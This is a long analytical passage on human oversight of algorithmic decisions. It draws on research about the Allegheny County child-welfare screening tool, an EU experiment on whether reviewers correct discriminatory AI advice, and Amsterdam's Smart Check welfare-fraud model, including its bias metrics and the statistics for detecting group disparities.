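Screeners might correct the tool's errors but introduce prejudices of their own. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, compared what screeners did in the tool's first two years with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child with a score of 15 or more. Under that policy, the investigation rate would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. With screeners using the tool, the gap was 9 points.

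The county then sent the researchers better data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, repeated the work. The main result survived:

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
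| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Screeners with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |

In the original data, the tool alone predicted outcomes 4.5 points more accurately than screeners using it, but in the new data it was 2 points less accurate. The researchers no longer think their data can show which is more accurate. The hypothetical policy would also have investigated more children of both races than screeners did, and a different cut-off might have produced a different racial gap.

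Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the county never meant to use the tool without people, so screeners using it should be compared with screeners before they had it. They studied reports from 2010 to 2020. Before the tool, the county was 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report about a Black child than one about a white child, and the tool narrowed this gap by 3.3 points. Much of the change came from high-risk reports, for which the software selects an investigation by default. Rittenhouse's two co-authors, Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan, helped build the tool, so they have an interest in the result. But *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with a similar tool in Colorado, also found that giving workers the score reduced racial disparities, in this case among low-risk children.

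These findings are compatible. Screeners using the tool produced a smaller gap than the tool would have alone, and probably a somewhat smaller one than screeners had before they used it. The size of the second improvement is uncertain because the corrected figures in the table show a fall of less than one point. Discretion does not narrow such gaps everywhere, and Cheng and colleagues cite research on bail hearings in which judges who departed from a risk score made racial disparities worse.

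### A doubtful case

Suppose a neighbour rings the hotline in January because two children, aged five and nine, have been playing outside without coats. She has seen no injuries, and the children look well fed. The screener finds a long file. The father has an eleven-year-old drug conviction, and the mother had treatment for addiction nine years ago. The children's grandmother reported the parents four times during a custody dispute that ended four years ago, but none of her reports led to a case. The screen shows the high-risk protocol, with an investigation already selected.

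Overriding the default for a high score because the complaint is minor would defeat the tool's purpose. The score isn't meant to measure how serious the complaint is. The county introduced the tool partly for calls like this one, in which the caller has little to tell and the family's history may point to a danger she can't see.

The age of the records is not enough either. Kawakami and colleagues watched a screener set aside a parent's criminal history because the last ten years were clean and the parent seemed to have started a new life. The screener may well have been right. But the model may already give less weight to old convictions, and a screener who then discounts them herself counts their age twice. If the county won't tell her how the model treats old records, it is partly responsible for that mistake.

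She would do better to start by checking that every record belongs to the right person and that every adult in the file is still part of the children's lives. If the father moved away six years ago and has no contact with them, his conviction is weak evidence about their safety. She can run the score again without him to see how much he affects it, provided she records both results and doesn't keep removing relatives until she gets the score she wants.

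Then she should look for facts that the records lack. She can ring the neighbour back to ask how often this happens and whether an adult was nearby. She can also check whether anyone ever confirmed the allegations in the grandmother's old reports. If the case is still unclear, the supervisor can send the file back for more enquiries. The screener has to be as willing to find that the risk is higher than the score suggests as to find that it is lower. For example, the neighbour might mention on the second call that the children are often outside after dark because nobody answers the door.

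If the screener finds that the father is long gone, the score drops to 11 without him, and the grandmother's allegations were all part of the dispute, the screener has good grounds to recommend an override. If the father lives at home, the neighbour doesn't pick up, and the screener merely thinks the grandmother sounded petty, the default should stand.

In a harder, intermediate version of the case, the father lives at home, every record is correct, the grandmother's reports look like retaliation, and the mother has been well for nine years. Sensible supervisors could disagree about this family. A child can die if a danger is missed, while an investigator can close a needless case within weeks, so it seems right to lean towards investigating when the evidence is evenly balanced. That can't be a rule for every doubtful call, though, because investigations frighten families. The county also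 has a limited number of investigators, so visiting this family may mean not visiting another. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the county investigated about 45 percent of discretionary reports both before and after it adopted the tool, probably because it didn't have the staff to investigate more.

### Reasons for an override

A screener has good reason to override the score when she knows a fact that bears on the child's safety and that the score does not already reflect. The score may be missing information, as with the visiting relative, or may use a faulty input, such as a record attached to the wrong man. A case may also lie outside the data the developers used to train the model. If a family moved to Pittsburgh last month, the county may have almost no records of them, and a low score will reflect that lack of records. The screener should give such a score little weight and rely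 on what the caller tells her.

Sympathy may prompt a screener to look more closely, but it is not a good reason. She will probably feel it more readily for parents who talk and live as she does, and a family shouldn't need to be likeable to avoid an investigation. Habit is not a good reason either, because a screener who acts from habit relies on the facts of earlier cases instead of this one, and after dismissing fifty complaints about coats she may stop asking how cold it was.

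Fear of blame can make screeners investigate too much, because they dread a newspaper story about a dead child. It can also make them stick to the software's default, because they fear their manager and nobody gets into trouble for agreeing with the software. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services acknowledges that some screeners felt pressure to follow the tool's recommendations or were reluctant to do the extra work that disagreeing required. Accepting a doubtful score for either reason is as much a failure of oversight as overriding a sound score out of pity.

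### Treating like cases alike

Someone who cares most about consistency might want to take these decisions away from screeners altogether. A public agency must treat like cases alike, and before 2016 a family's chances depended partly on which screener took the call. The tool seems to have reduced this dependence. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that racial disparities varied less between screeners after the county introduced it. On this view, every override makes the outcome depend partly on the screener again, however good the screener's intentions.

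The principle is sound, but it doesn't settle which cases are alike. Two families can have identical files even though one father is in prison and the other is at home. Families with the same problem can also have different files. The first version of the tool used records of publicly funded mental-health and addiction treatment, so a parent who went to a public clinic could have a record that a parent with a private doctor lacked. If the county followed the scores strictly, it would be consistent only in applying the same formula to everyone. It would ignore the imprisoned father's absence and count the use of a public clinic against the poorer parent.

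Screeners must also use their discretion consistently. If a father's absence justifies an override today, it must also justify one tomorrow for a family the screener likes less. She can test her reason by imagining it as a rule for the whole office. It would be reasonable for every screener to disregard the record of an adult who has no contact with the child, but not to disregard a record because the mother seems likeable.

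When screeners keep overriding the score for the same good reason, they should tell the people who maintain the tool, so that families no longer depend on an individual screener noticing the problem. This has worked at least once. In 2018 the county added categories of allegation in response to screeners who wanted the score to reflect what callers were reporting. Kawakami and colleagues found the categories too coarse to carry much context, so the change reduced the need for overrides but did not remove it.

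### Checking the overrides

An obvious safeguard is to make staff record why they departed from the score, though how much this helps depends on which reasons the form accepts. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied transcripts of caseworkers discussing such scores. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm relied too much on history or lacked context, and they rarely changed their decisions to match it. Those complaints are often true, but they fit almost any family. A useful form would require a particular fact, its source, and the reason the score probably doesn't reflect it.

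If only overrides require written reasons, screeners may follow the score to avoid the paperwork. The county could instead ask for a sentence or two whenever a screener marks a case as doubtful, whether or not she follows the score. Asking for this in every case would be impractical with more than 80 decisions a day.

Every case already gets a second opinion, because a supervisor decides it. But Kawakami and colleagues watched two supervisors make 14 decisions in an hour and a half, or about six minutes for each. Supervisors also receive the score and the screener's recommendation along with the file, so they may anchor on both. For the most doubtful cases, a colleague could read the file and form a view before seeing either. Screeners would also benefit from forming a view before seeing the score. Cheng and colleagues report that screeners make their recommendation before running the tool,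 while Kawakami and colleagues report that they use the score to make it. The county should require screeners to record their judgement before they see the score, so that any later change of mind is visible.

Reviewing many overrides together could reveal a supervisor who never departs from the default or a screener who makes exceptions mainly for one kind of family. In 2024 the Allegheny County Department of Human Services planned to give screeners feedback on when their overrides improved or weakened decisions. Screeners need this feedback because, according to Rittenhouse and colleagues, before the tool they never learned what happened to the families they screened.

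Some mistakes are much easier to see than others. If a screener investigates despite a low score, the investigator will report what she found. If a supervisor overrides a high score, nobody visits, and the county will learn of an error only if someone reports the child again or the child gets hurt. Feedback based on outcomes alone will therefore make decisions not to investigate look better than they are. Judging screeners by whether children are later removed from the home also favors the tool, because removal is what the tool predicts, while screeners are also trying to judge whether a child is safe now. Stapleton and colleagues compare this to scoring players at a game they aren't playing. An experienced colleague should also reread a sample of the cases that nobody investigated, and judge each decision by what the screener could have known at the time.

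## The European Commission's experiment on reviewers and discrimination

Screeners using the software in Allegheny County produced a smaller racial gap than the software would have produced alone. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested whether hiring and lending professionals would notice and correct a system's discrimination, as policymakers often expect reviewers to do. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) found that these professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one, and that their own preferences also influenced their decisions.

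### How the experiment worked

The researchers wanted choices with real consequences, so they first recruited real applicants. In February 2023, 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany did two tasks. In the first, which stood in for a job, they had five minutes to add up as many sets of four small numbers as they could. The second stood in for a loan. If a banker gave them 100 points, the points would become 300, and they could then pay back any amount, including nothing.

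The team used the results to train software that predicted who would do well at the sums and who would repay. The "fair" AI used age, education, income and an interview score from a short questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence. The "generic" AI also used gender and nationality, and it gave better grades to men and to Germans. The team left these two characteristics out of the fair AI after trying to correct for them with a more sophisticated method, which didn't give good enough results. The fair AI was fair only in a narrow sense, because it still used age, and income may partly stand in for gender. Experts at a later workshop doubted that leaving out sensitive characteristics guarantees fairness.

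That summer, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in the two countries acted as reviewers. Each chose between two applicants twelve times. Of these reviewers, 460 worked alone, 474 had advice from the fair AI, and 477 had advice from the generic AI. Their bonus, typically a few euros, depended on how well one of their chosen applicants performed. Before choosing, they all stated which characteristics mattered to them and which type of applicant they preferred. The researchers told those using the generic AI that it took gender and nationality into account, and that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

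### What the reviewers did with the advice

Even when the software strongly favoured one applicant, reviewers chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. They followed the fair AI no more often than the generic one, contrary to the researchers' prediction. The EU Policy Lab, the Commission team that ran the study, wrote in *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) that reviewers were just as likely to follow either system. This is accurate, but readers could easily take it to mean that reviewers deferred to both. The team's conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), attributes the reviewers' behaviour to algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement.

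Rejecting the advice cost them money:

| Average result | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points repaid on a loan of 100 | 109 | 107 | 110 |
| Points repaid if the banker had always followed the AI | – | 115 | 120 |
| Correct sums by the person hired | 59 | 60 | 60 |
| Correct sums if the recruiter had always followed the AI | – | 61 | 65 |

The figures probably overstate the benefit of following the AI, because the team trained the software on the same 528 people it later graded. But they show that the system that discriminated also paid better, which may be true in many real jobs as well.

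The advice had a weak influence on reviewers, but it affected who was chosen. Reviewers working alone tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared. With the generic AI, male reviewers came to favour men. The study's executive summary describes this as a bias against women in general, but the detailed results show it only among male reviewers. The generic AI also made reviewers less likely to choose Italians. Gaudeul and colleagues contradict themselves on which reviewers changed more, naming the Italians in one passage and the Germans in another. The Italian reviewers had shown no bias against Italians when working alone.

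Reviewers' own biases persisted with the fair AI, and German reviewers still favoured Germans. Across the study, people who had stated a stronger preference for a gender or nationality chose it more often. This link was about equally strong with either AI or with none.

This last result bears on the economist T. A. Khan's worry that unbiased software could make a prejudiced person discriminate more effectively. Suppose a woman would do work of quality 7 and a man work of quality 6, and the recruiter hires a woman only if she is at least two points better. If accurate software gives him both figures, he hires the man. If he has to guess, he may rate the woman 8 and the man 5, and hire her. Gaudeul and colleagues looked for this effect and found no clear sign of it.

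### Passing on bias and adding it

A reviewer can pass on the system's bias by accepting advice that penalizes an applicant for their gender or nationality, or add her own by rejecting sound advice for the same kind of reason. She can pass on bias simply by deferring to the system or not paying attention. Employers want more independence when they urge reviewers to question the software, but reviewers also need independence to add their own bias, so a campaign against automation bias could reduce the first failure and increase the second.

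The reviewers leaned towards women and the generic AI leaned towards men, so their biases partly cancelled out, and the overall gender gap in the reviewers' choices was smaller with the generic AI than with no AI. But a woman who lost a place because the software marked her down for being a woman was still wronged, even if another reviewer passed over a man for being a man. An auditor who looked only at totals might miss this and call the smaller gap an improvement. Reviewers owe each applicant a duty not to discriminate, so they can't fulfil it by getting the average right.

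### Company interest and fairness

After the experiment, the researchers interviewed thirteen of the professionals, and seven of them also joined group discussions. Participants had rated fairness about as important as efficiency in the survey, but many interviewees treated fairness as a matter for their employer. One German banker asked whose perspective he was supposed to take and added, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Others said they would follow company policy even if it favoured people with certain characteristics. Most interviewees did not know whether their employer had any organised way to prevent discrimination, although 71 percent of participants in the full experiment had reported that their company had a diversity policy.

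The banker has a point, since a loan officer isn't free to give away the bank's money and an employer may decide what a job requires. But the duty not to discriminate is owed to the applicant, so the employer can't release the reviewer from it. The case is harder when using gender and nationality improves the predictions, as it seemed to in the experiment. But if the duty didn't apply then, it would bind people only when discrimination was unprofitable. An Italian who would repay a loan should not be refused one because of how other Italians behaved.

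Research cited by Gaudeul and colleagues may explain why reviewers don't feel this pressure. Maryam Ghasemaghaei and Nima Kordzadeh found that people who follow a biased algorithm do not necessarily feel guilty. These people may think the responsibility lies with whoever told them to use the algorithm.

### When the candidates are equally good

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, found much more deference. They asked 528 people to screen résumés across 1,526 scenarios with the help of a simulated AI that favoured candidates of a particular race. The participants, all in the US, considered applicants for sixteen occupations, from housekeeper to computer systems analyst, according to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. The researchers controlled the quality of the résumés and used names and affinity group memberships to indicate whether a candidate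 was White, Black, Hispanic or Asian.

HR Dive reported that people who worked alone or with a neutral AI chose White and non-White candidates at equal rates. When the AI was moderately biased, their preferences matched its recommendations, whichever group it favoured. When it was severely biased, their choices were only slightly less biased than its recommendations. *BiasLab* (2026), a later paper on bias in language models, reports that participants selected the favoured candidates up to 90 percent of the time.

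The American figure of 90 percent and the European figure of 55 percent measure different things, but the participants also faced different choices. The European professionals compared applicants who could differ in age, education, income and interview score, so they had many grounds for disagreeing with the software. They could also see its grade for each characteristic. The American participants chose between candidates of similar quality, and a recommendation may have been the only difference between them. People are probably most open to biased advice when they think it hardly matters whom they pick.

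This bias, like the accent penalty that only a technician's dashboard would reveal, doesn't show in single decisions. A reviewer can defend choosing either of two equally good candidates, but not choosing the White one nine times out of ten. Wilson and her co-authors argue in Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* that rules requiring a human in the loop don't address this, because people can't adequately identify the bias in their own decisions.

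### Harsh marks with an AI label

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, studied how the supposed source of an error affects whether reviewers correct it. In their preregistered experiment, education experts reviewed identical student work with a deliberately wrong score. The score was either too harsh or too lenient, and its label attributed it to either a person or an AI. According to Silicon Canals, the participants were 1,339 working teachers in Greece, and in one example the work deserved eight points but was given five. The screen showed everything a teacher needed to spot the mistake.

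The researchers measured the "grading fairness gap", which is how far the teacher's revised mark remained from a fair one. Despite its name, it does not compare groups of students. When the original score was too harsh, the gap was 22 percent larger under an AI label, according to The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers*. For example, if teachers left a student one point short when they thought a colleague had marked the work, they would leave her about 1.2 points short when they thought software had. When the original score was too lenient, the label made no statistically significant difference.

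The experiment studied error rather than discrimination, but if a grading system marked one group of pupils too harshly, teachers like these would probably pass on more of the harm than if a colleague had done the marking. Distrust of AI doesn't seem to prevent this. Dolan (2026) reports in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* that the teachers deferred to AI even though they said they were sceptical of it. Two of the researchers have since registered a trial with Hedier Tajali, *Teacher Biases and AI* (2026), which compares the grades teachers give to identical work under different student names. Its results should help show which biases teachers add themselves.

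### How far the experiments apply to real work

Adding up numbers for five minutes and sharing points with a stranger are poor substitutes for doing a job and repaying a loan. The European participants noticed this. Some considered income irrelevant to hiring, and others wanted a résumé or more detail about the applicant's circumstances. With so little information, a reviewer may rely on nationality more than she would with a full file. But she has also just answered questions about which gender and nationality she prefers, and she knows that researchers will see her choices. That could make her more careful than usual, and it might explain some of the preference for women.

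Real reviewers also face conflicting pressures. The risk that a rejected applicant will complain or sue gives them a reason to be fair, but deadlines and managers give them reasons to approve whatever the system recommends. Neither 55 nor 90 percent is therefore a sensible estimate for a real office, but the experiments do undermine the assumption that adding a person to a biased system will remove the bias.

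### What might help

Gaudeul and colleagues warned participants that the generic AI discriminated, but these participants rated it as no less fair than others rated the fair AI. The software also showed how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade, but this did not make reviewers avoid the discriminatory advice either. The warning may still have done some good, but the experiment could not test this because every user of the generic AI received it.

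Bias training for overseers is harder to judge because Gaudeul and colleagues suggest it but did not test it. They cite an experiment by Ekaterina Jussupow and colleagues in which only evaluators who were aware of gender stereotypes relied less on a gender-biased AI. This is mildly encouraging, though people who already know about stereotypes may differ in other ways from people who learn about them on a course.

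Another proposal is to have recruiters take a test of their unconscious biases before they choose. Tech Policy Lab's *Co-Director-led study inspiring HR process changes* (2025) repeats this suggestion from an article in Inc. magazine, which drew on the work of Wilson and colleagues. However, the test targets the reviewer's own bias, and the participants in the Wilson study chose evenly when they worked without AI. The test would help them only if it also made them more suspicious of the AI's advice, and any effect might fade over a year of screening.

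Judging a case before seeing the advice protects a reviewer against anchoring on a biased recommendation, but it doesn't correct a preference she already had and may make her more attached to it. The European participants stated their general preferences before they saw any advice, which is different from judging each pair of applicants first. Because participants in every group did this, the experiment can't show whether stating preferences first made anyone fairer.

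Changing the software had the clearest effect. The fair AI removed the gender bias in the choices but not the German reviewers' preference for Germans. Employers should therefore fix the system first rather than count on reviewers to compensate, but they still need to check what the reviewers do.

### What a reviewer still owes each applicant

Even if good intentions fail this often, there are still reasons to keep the reviewer. *Better Together?*, an article on the EU's AI Act that shares its title with the Colorado field experiment, says human oversight might serve fairness by reducing bias, making a person accountable where a machine can't be, and bringing in empathy and attention to individual circumstances. The experiments weaken the first claim much more than the other two. A rejected applicant still benefits from having someone who must give reasons and can consider a fact the software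 ignored.

The conference paper by Gaudeul and colleagues includes a sample screen that illustrates the duty. Applicant A is a German man aged 18 to 34, and applicant B is an Italian woman aged 35 to 54. The software gives them the same grades for education, income and interview. It marks him up for his gender, nationality and age, and her down for her gender and nationality. His overall grade is a plus, and hers is a minus.

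A conscientious reviewer should disregard the overall grade. Without gender and nationality, only a small advantage for youth remains, and EU employment law also restricts age discrimination. She should then return to the job's criteria. The man has somewhat more education, although the software gave both applicants the same grade for it. If the job requires that education, she can choose him on that basis and record the reason. If it doesn't, she should treat them as tied and look for better evidence, perhaps by interviewing both. She may still end up agreeing with the software, but she will have a reason she could give the woman.

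This only works if somebody set the criteria before seeing the applicants' names. A reviewer who decides afterwards that education matters can always find a respectable reason to choose the person she already liked. The same goes for impressions from interviews. The professionals thought they judged soft qualities better than any software could, and they may be right, but Gaudeul and colleagues point out that bias can also easily enter through interviews.

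She could also ask herself whether she would make the same choice if the two applicants swapped nationalities, though people answer such questions badly. Half of the European professionals said they preferred male applicants, yet those who worked alone tended to choose women. People who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely than others to have followed it. A duty to know one's own tendencies therefore requires looking at a record of one's past decisions as well as introspection, and the employer has to provide that record, as the EU Policy Lab recommends.

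The professionals also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the software, and reviewers should press for it before they need it. Reviewers need to know which characteristics may count, what to do when applicants are tied, and whom to ask when the system's reasons are hidden. If the company says it prefers applicants of one nationality, they should not follow that guidance.

Finally, a reviewer should certify only what she has checked. A reviewer who, like Wilson's participants, sees a few good résumés and a recommendation can confirm that the chosen candidate is qualified and that she had a job-related reason for the choice, but not that the system treats racial groups equally, because nothing on her screen shows that. If the form includes a statement that the process was free of bias, she should decline to sign it and state in writing what she did check.

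## Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model and monitoring for bias

A reviewer who sees only individual cases cannot tell whether a system treats groups equally, so someone has to monitor its results across all cases. Amsterdam's welfare department took this job more seriously than most. From 2019 it developed Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate, and tested it repeatedly for bias. The first version was biased against migrants. The developers corrected this, but in a live pilot in 2023 the model seemed to be biased in the opposite direction, and the city stopped the project. These details come from the city's documents and a joint investigation by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

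### What the city wanted

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to an investigator. Investigators can demand bank records, summon applicants to city hall and visit their homes unannounced. Payments may be late during an investigation. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a reprint of MIT Technology Review's article.

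The city wanted Smart Check to replace the caseworker's initial review. It hoped the model would be less biased than its caseworkers and would let it investigate fewer people while finding errors in a larger share of those investigated. According to one document, the projected savings were €2.4 million a year. The city also wanted to avoid anything like the national childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud.

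The model scored each application on 15 items, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses, and flagged those that scored above 0.56. The developers trained it on 3,400 past investigations and chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect. They left out gender, nationality and age, and also postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity. According to *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the city's public Algorithm Register, one employee would check whether a flagged application merited investigation, another would investigate it, and a third would decide on the benefit.

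### The welfare clients' council

In late 2021 the team presented its plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates. Openresearch.amsterdam, a local research platform, summarises the council's reply of March 2022. The council argued that treating year of birth as a sign of fraud was discriminatory, and that the city was processing a lot of personal data to find a few irregularities. It also objected that the city was using algorithms on its citizens without transparency or democratic control. It wrote that only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent and that the city should stop.

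The city removed age and some other inputs and continued with the project. It used the council's advice to improve the design, although the council's main advice was not to build the model. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have agreed, because there was "too much emotion in that group". He may have been right, but his doubt doesn't answer the argument about proportionality. Elected politicians also had little say, because members of the city council learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to start.

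An advisory body doesn't need a veto, but a city that goes ahead against the advice of the people it will investigate owes them a reason. Amsterdam's bias tests could not provide one because they addressed only the complaint about discrimination.

### Four measures of the same model

Several measures of bias are possible, and they can disagree about the same model. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the first version of Smart Check, to which the last column adds the ratio between the groups:

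| Measure | Formula | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | flagged ÷ everyone in the group | 34.6% | 53.0% | 1.53 |
| False discovery rate | wrongly flagged ÷ flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% | 0.84 |
| False-positive share | wrongly flagged ÷ everyone in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% | 1.29 |
| False-positive rate | wrongly flagged ÷ those who did not merit investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% | 1.70 |

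The model flagged non-Dutch applicants at 1.53 times the rate of Dutch applicants, a figure known as the selection-rate ratio. However, Dutch applicants fared worse on the false discovery rate, because a flag on one of them was more likely to be a mistake.

The city chose to equalise the false-positive share across groups, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The aim is sensible, but the measure divides the number of people wrongly flagged by everyone in the group, including people who do merit investigation. By this measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30 percent more likely to be wrongly flagged. Among applicants who had done nothing to merit investigation, non-Dutch applicants were 70 percent more likely to be flagged, and someone who filled in the form correctly would presumably care more about that figure.

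### Why the measures conflict

A group's base rate is the share of its members who really merit investigation. The measures are connected by a formula:

false-positive rate = selection rate × false discovery rate ÷ (1 − base rate)

Multiplying a group's selection rate by its false discovery rate gives the share of the group that the model wrongly flags. Dividing that by the share of the group that doesn't merit investigation gives the false-positive rate, the proportion of those people who are wrongly flagged. So if two groups have equal selection rates and equal false discovery rates but different base rates, their false-positive rates must differ, unless the model never flags anyone wrongly.

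Suppose two groups each have 1,000 applicants, and 200 in group A and 500 in group B merit investigation. A model flags 240 people in each group, 60 of them wrongly. In both groups, the selection rate is 24 percent, the false discovery rate is 25 percent, and the false-positive share is 6 percent. But the model has wrongly flagged 60 of the 800 blameless people in group A (7.5 percent) and 60 of the 500 in group B (12 percent). It would pass Amsterdam's test, but a blameless person in group B could still complain of being more likely to be flagged than a blameless person in group A.

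Lighthouse Reports goes further and claims that reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another. This is too strong, because a bad model can sometimes improve on several measures at once, even though the formula rules out perfect equality on all of them.

The base rates may be wrong. The figures for the first version imply that 47 percent of the Dutch applicants and 60 percent of the non-Dutch applicants merited investigation, but people made those judgements, and the city admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation. If investigators look harder at migrants, they will find more errors, and flags on migrants will look better justified than they are. The selection-rate ratio doesn't depend on such judgements, which is a reason to report it alongside whatever other measure the monitor chooses.

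### Correcting the first version

In May 2022 the city's analysts ran the model on real applications from the previous year. Staff reinvestigated the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Leaving nationality and gender out of the model had not prevented this, because other data can stand in for them. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few authorities do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers were instead more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

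The team then reweighted the training data, changing how much each past case counted. It gave more weight to Western applicants who had merited investigation and less to non-Western applicants who had. For applicants who had not merited investigation, it did the opposite. This weakened the link between nationality and risk that the model could learn. On the test data, the false-positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants became almost equal.

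The correction had the side effect of widening the gap in false discovery rates. It also widened the gap between full-time parents, whom the model was already more likely to flag wrongly, and other applicants. The city had not checked whether applicants had children, although its older scorecard for welfare applicants counted parenthood as a risk factor. The city also had some warning about such corrections. *Research into fair and explainable algorithms*, from the Dutch statistics office CBS, describes a study completed at the City of Amsterdam in 2020, which concluded that formulas for making algorithms fairer don't always work as promised.

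### The live pilot

The city ran nearly 1,600 applications through the corrected model in 2023. According to the journalists, the model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at identifying applications that merited investigation. It was now 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones.

Openresearch.amsterdam gives a more favourable account, reporting that the city's final evaluation found fewer false positives than under the old method and was inconclusive about bias. The sources also disagree about whether caseworkers reviewed the same applications during the pilot. Lighthouse Reports says that the model fully replaced them, so the city had nothing to compare it to. The journalists' account of the model's performance deserves more weight because they analysed the pilot's results themselves.

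The model probably flagged extra people because its threshold was too low for ordinary applicants. More than half of the training cases had merited investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of people. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, but the reweighting may have overcorrected, or the difference may partly have been chance.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot. De Koning said the city could not "definitely" say the model wasn't discriminating. He and others wanted about twelve more months to test and refine it. Groot Wassink later told the city council that he would have found it hard to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias". The council agreed with his decision the following April. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

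### Why a single reviewer cannot see group bias

A reviewer might handle 50 applications in a month, 25 from each of two groups. If the system flags 10 percent of one group and 14 percent of the other, a selection-rate ratio of 1.4, she will see an average of 2.5 flags in the first group and 3.5 in the second. However carefully she reads each file, she cannot distinguish a difference of one flag from chance.

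Statisticians compare such a difference with the variation that chance alone would produce:

z = (p₂ − p₁) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' flag rates, p is the rate for both groups together, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of cases. By convention, a z above about 2 is considered unlikely to be due to chance. With 25 cases per group, dividing the difference of 0.04 by about 0.092 gives a z of about 0.4. With 1,000 per group, the divisor is about 0.0145 and z is about 2.8. Only someone with the larger set of records can detect the bias, although it is the same size in both calculations.

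Even she may miss the difference, because observed rates vary by chance around the true ones. A test with 1,000 cases per group would fail to detect it about one time in five. An observed difference that could be due to chance is therefore weak evidence that the groups are treated equally.

The same arithmetic applies to the pilot. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10 percent of the men. If women were 22 percent more likely to be wrongly flagged, their rate would be 12.2 percent and z would be about 1.4, a difference that chance could easily produce. If the model wrongly flagged 20 percent of the men, with the same relative gap, z would be about 2.1. These error rates are invented, but they show why an evaluator could reasonably call the result inconclusive.

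Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that reweighting by nationality might still leave migrant women worse off, or migrant women in certain postcodes. Small numbers strengthen his objection, because each division leaves fewer cases to compare, and the monitor soon has only 25 per group again. She can't rule out every bias of this kind, so she should list the groups that were too small to test.

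### Deciding beforehand when to stop

The monitor should choose her measure before she sees any results. With four measures and half a dozen characteristics to choose from, someone who wants the model to pass or fail can usually find a comparison that supports them. She should also consult a lawyer, because passing a statistical test doesn't make a model lawful. Eindhoven University of Technology's *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026) says that lawyers and data scientists are often unsure how far such measures overlap with the legal test for discrimination.

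She also needs a threshold for stopping. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, Groot Wassink ended the project because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. No test could have given him that certainty, because a limited number of cases can show only that a difference is probably small. The city doesn't expect such certainty from people. In a 2024 draft letter to the city council, *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, the municipality concedes that it cannot prevent bias in the handling of applications, because everyone has biases.

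A workable rule would set one condition for stopping and another for expanding. For example, the city could stop using the model if one group's false-positive rate was more than 1.25 times another's and the difference was unlikely to be due to chance. It could expand the model's use only once the data showed that a ratio above 1.25 was unlikely. If the results met neither condition, it could keep testing without consequences for applicants, as it had in 2022. De Koning could have had his twelve months under this rule, although the Participation Council's objection to the use of personal data would still have applied.

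The rule should also set the test dates in advance, since a monitor who checks every month and stops at the first z above 2 will eventually raise a false alarm. It should name someone with the authority to stop the model. A team should decide how much bias is too much before it has spent four years and half a million euros.

The rule should also cover what happens after a stop. Amsterdam went back to caseworkers whose selections its own analysis had found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, found this part of the decision difficult, and the ethics consultant Jiahao Chen asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human agents. One answer is that a single model applies the same bias to every application, while caseworkers differ. That justifies testing the model more strictly, but it doesn't justify leaving the caseworkers untested. The city promised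 a report on human bias in its welfare process but postponed it several times.

### Collecting the data and publishing the results

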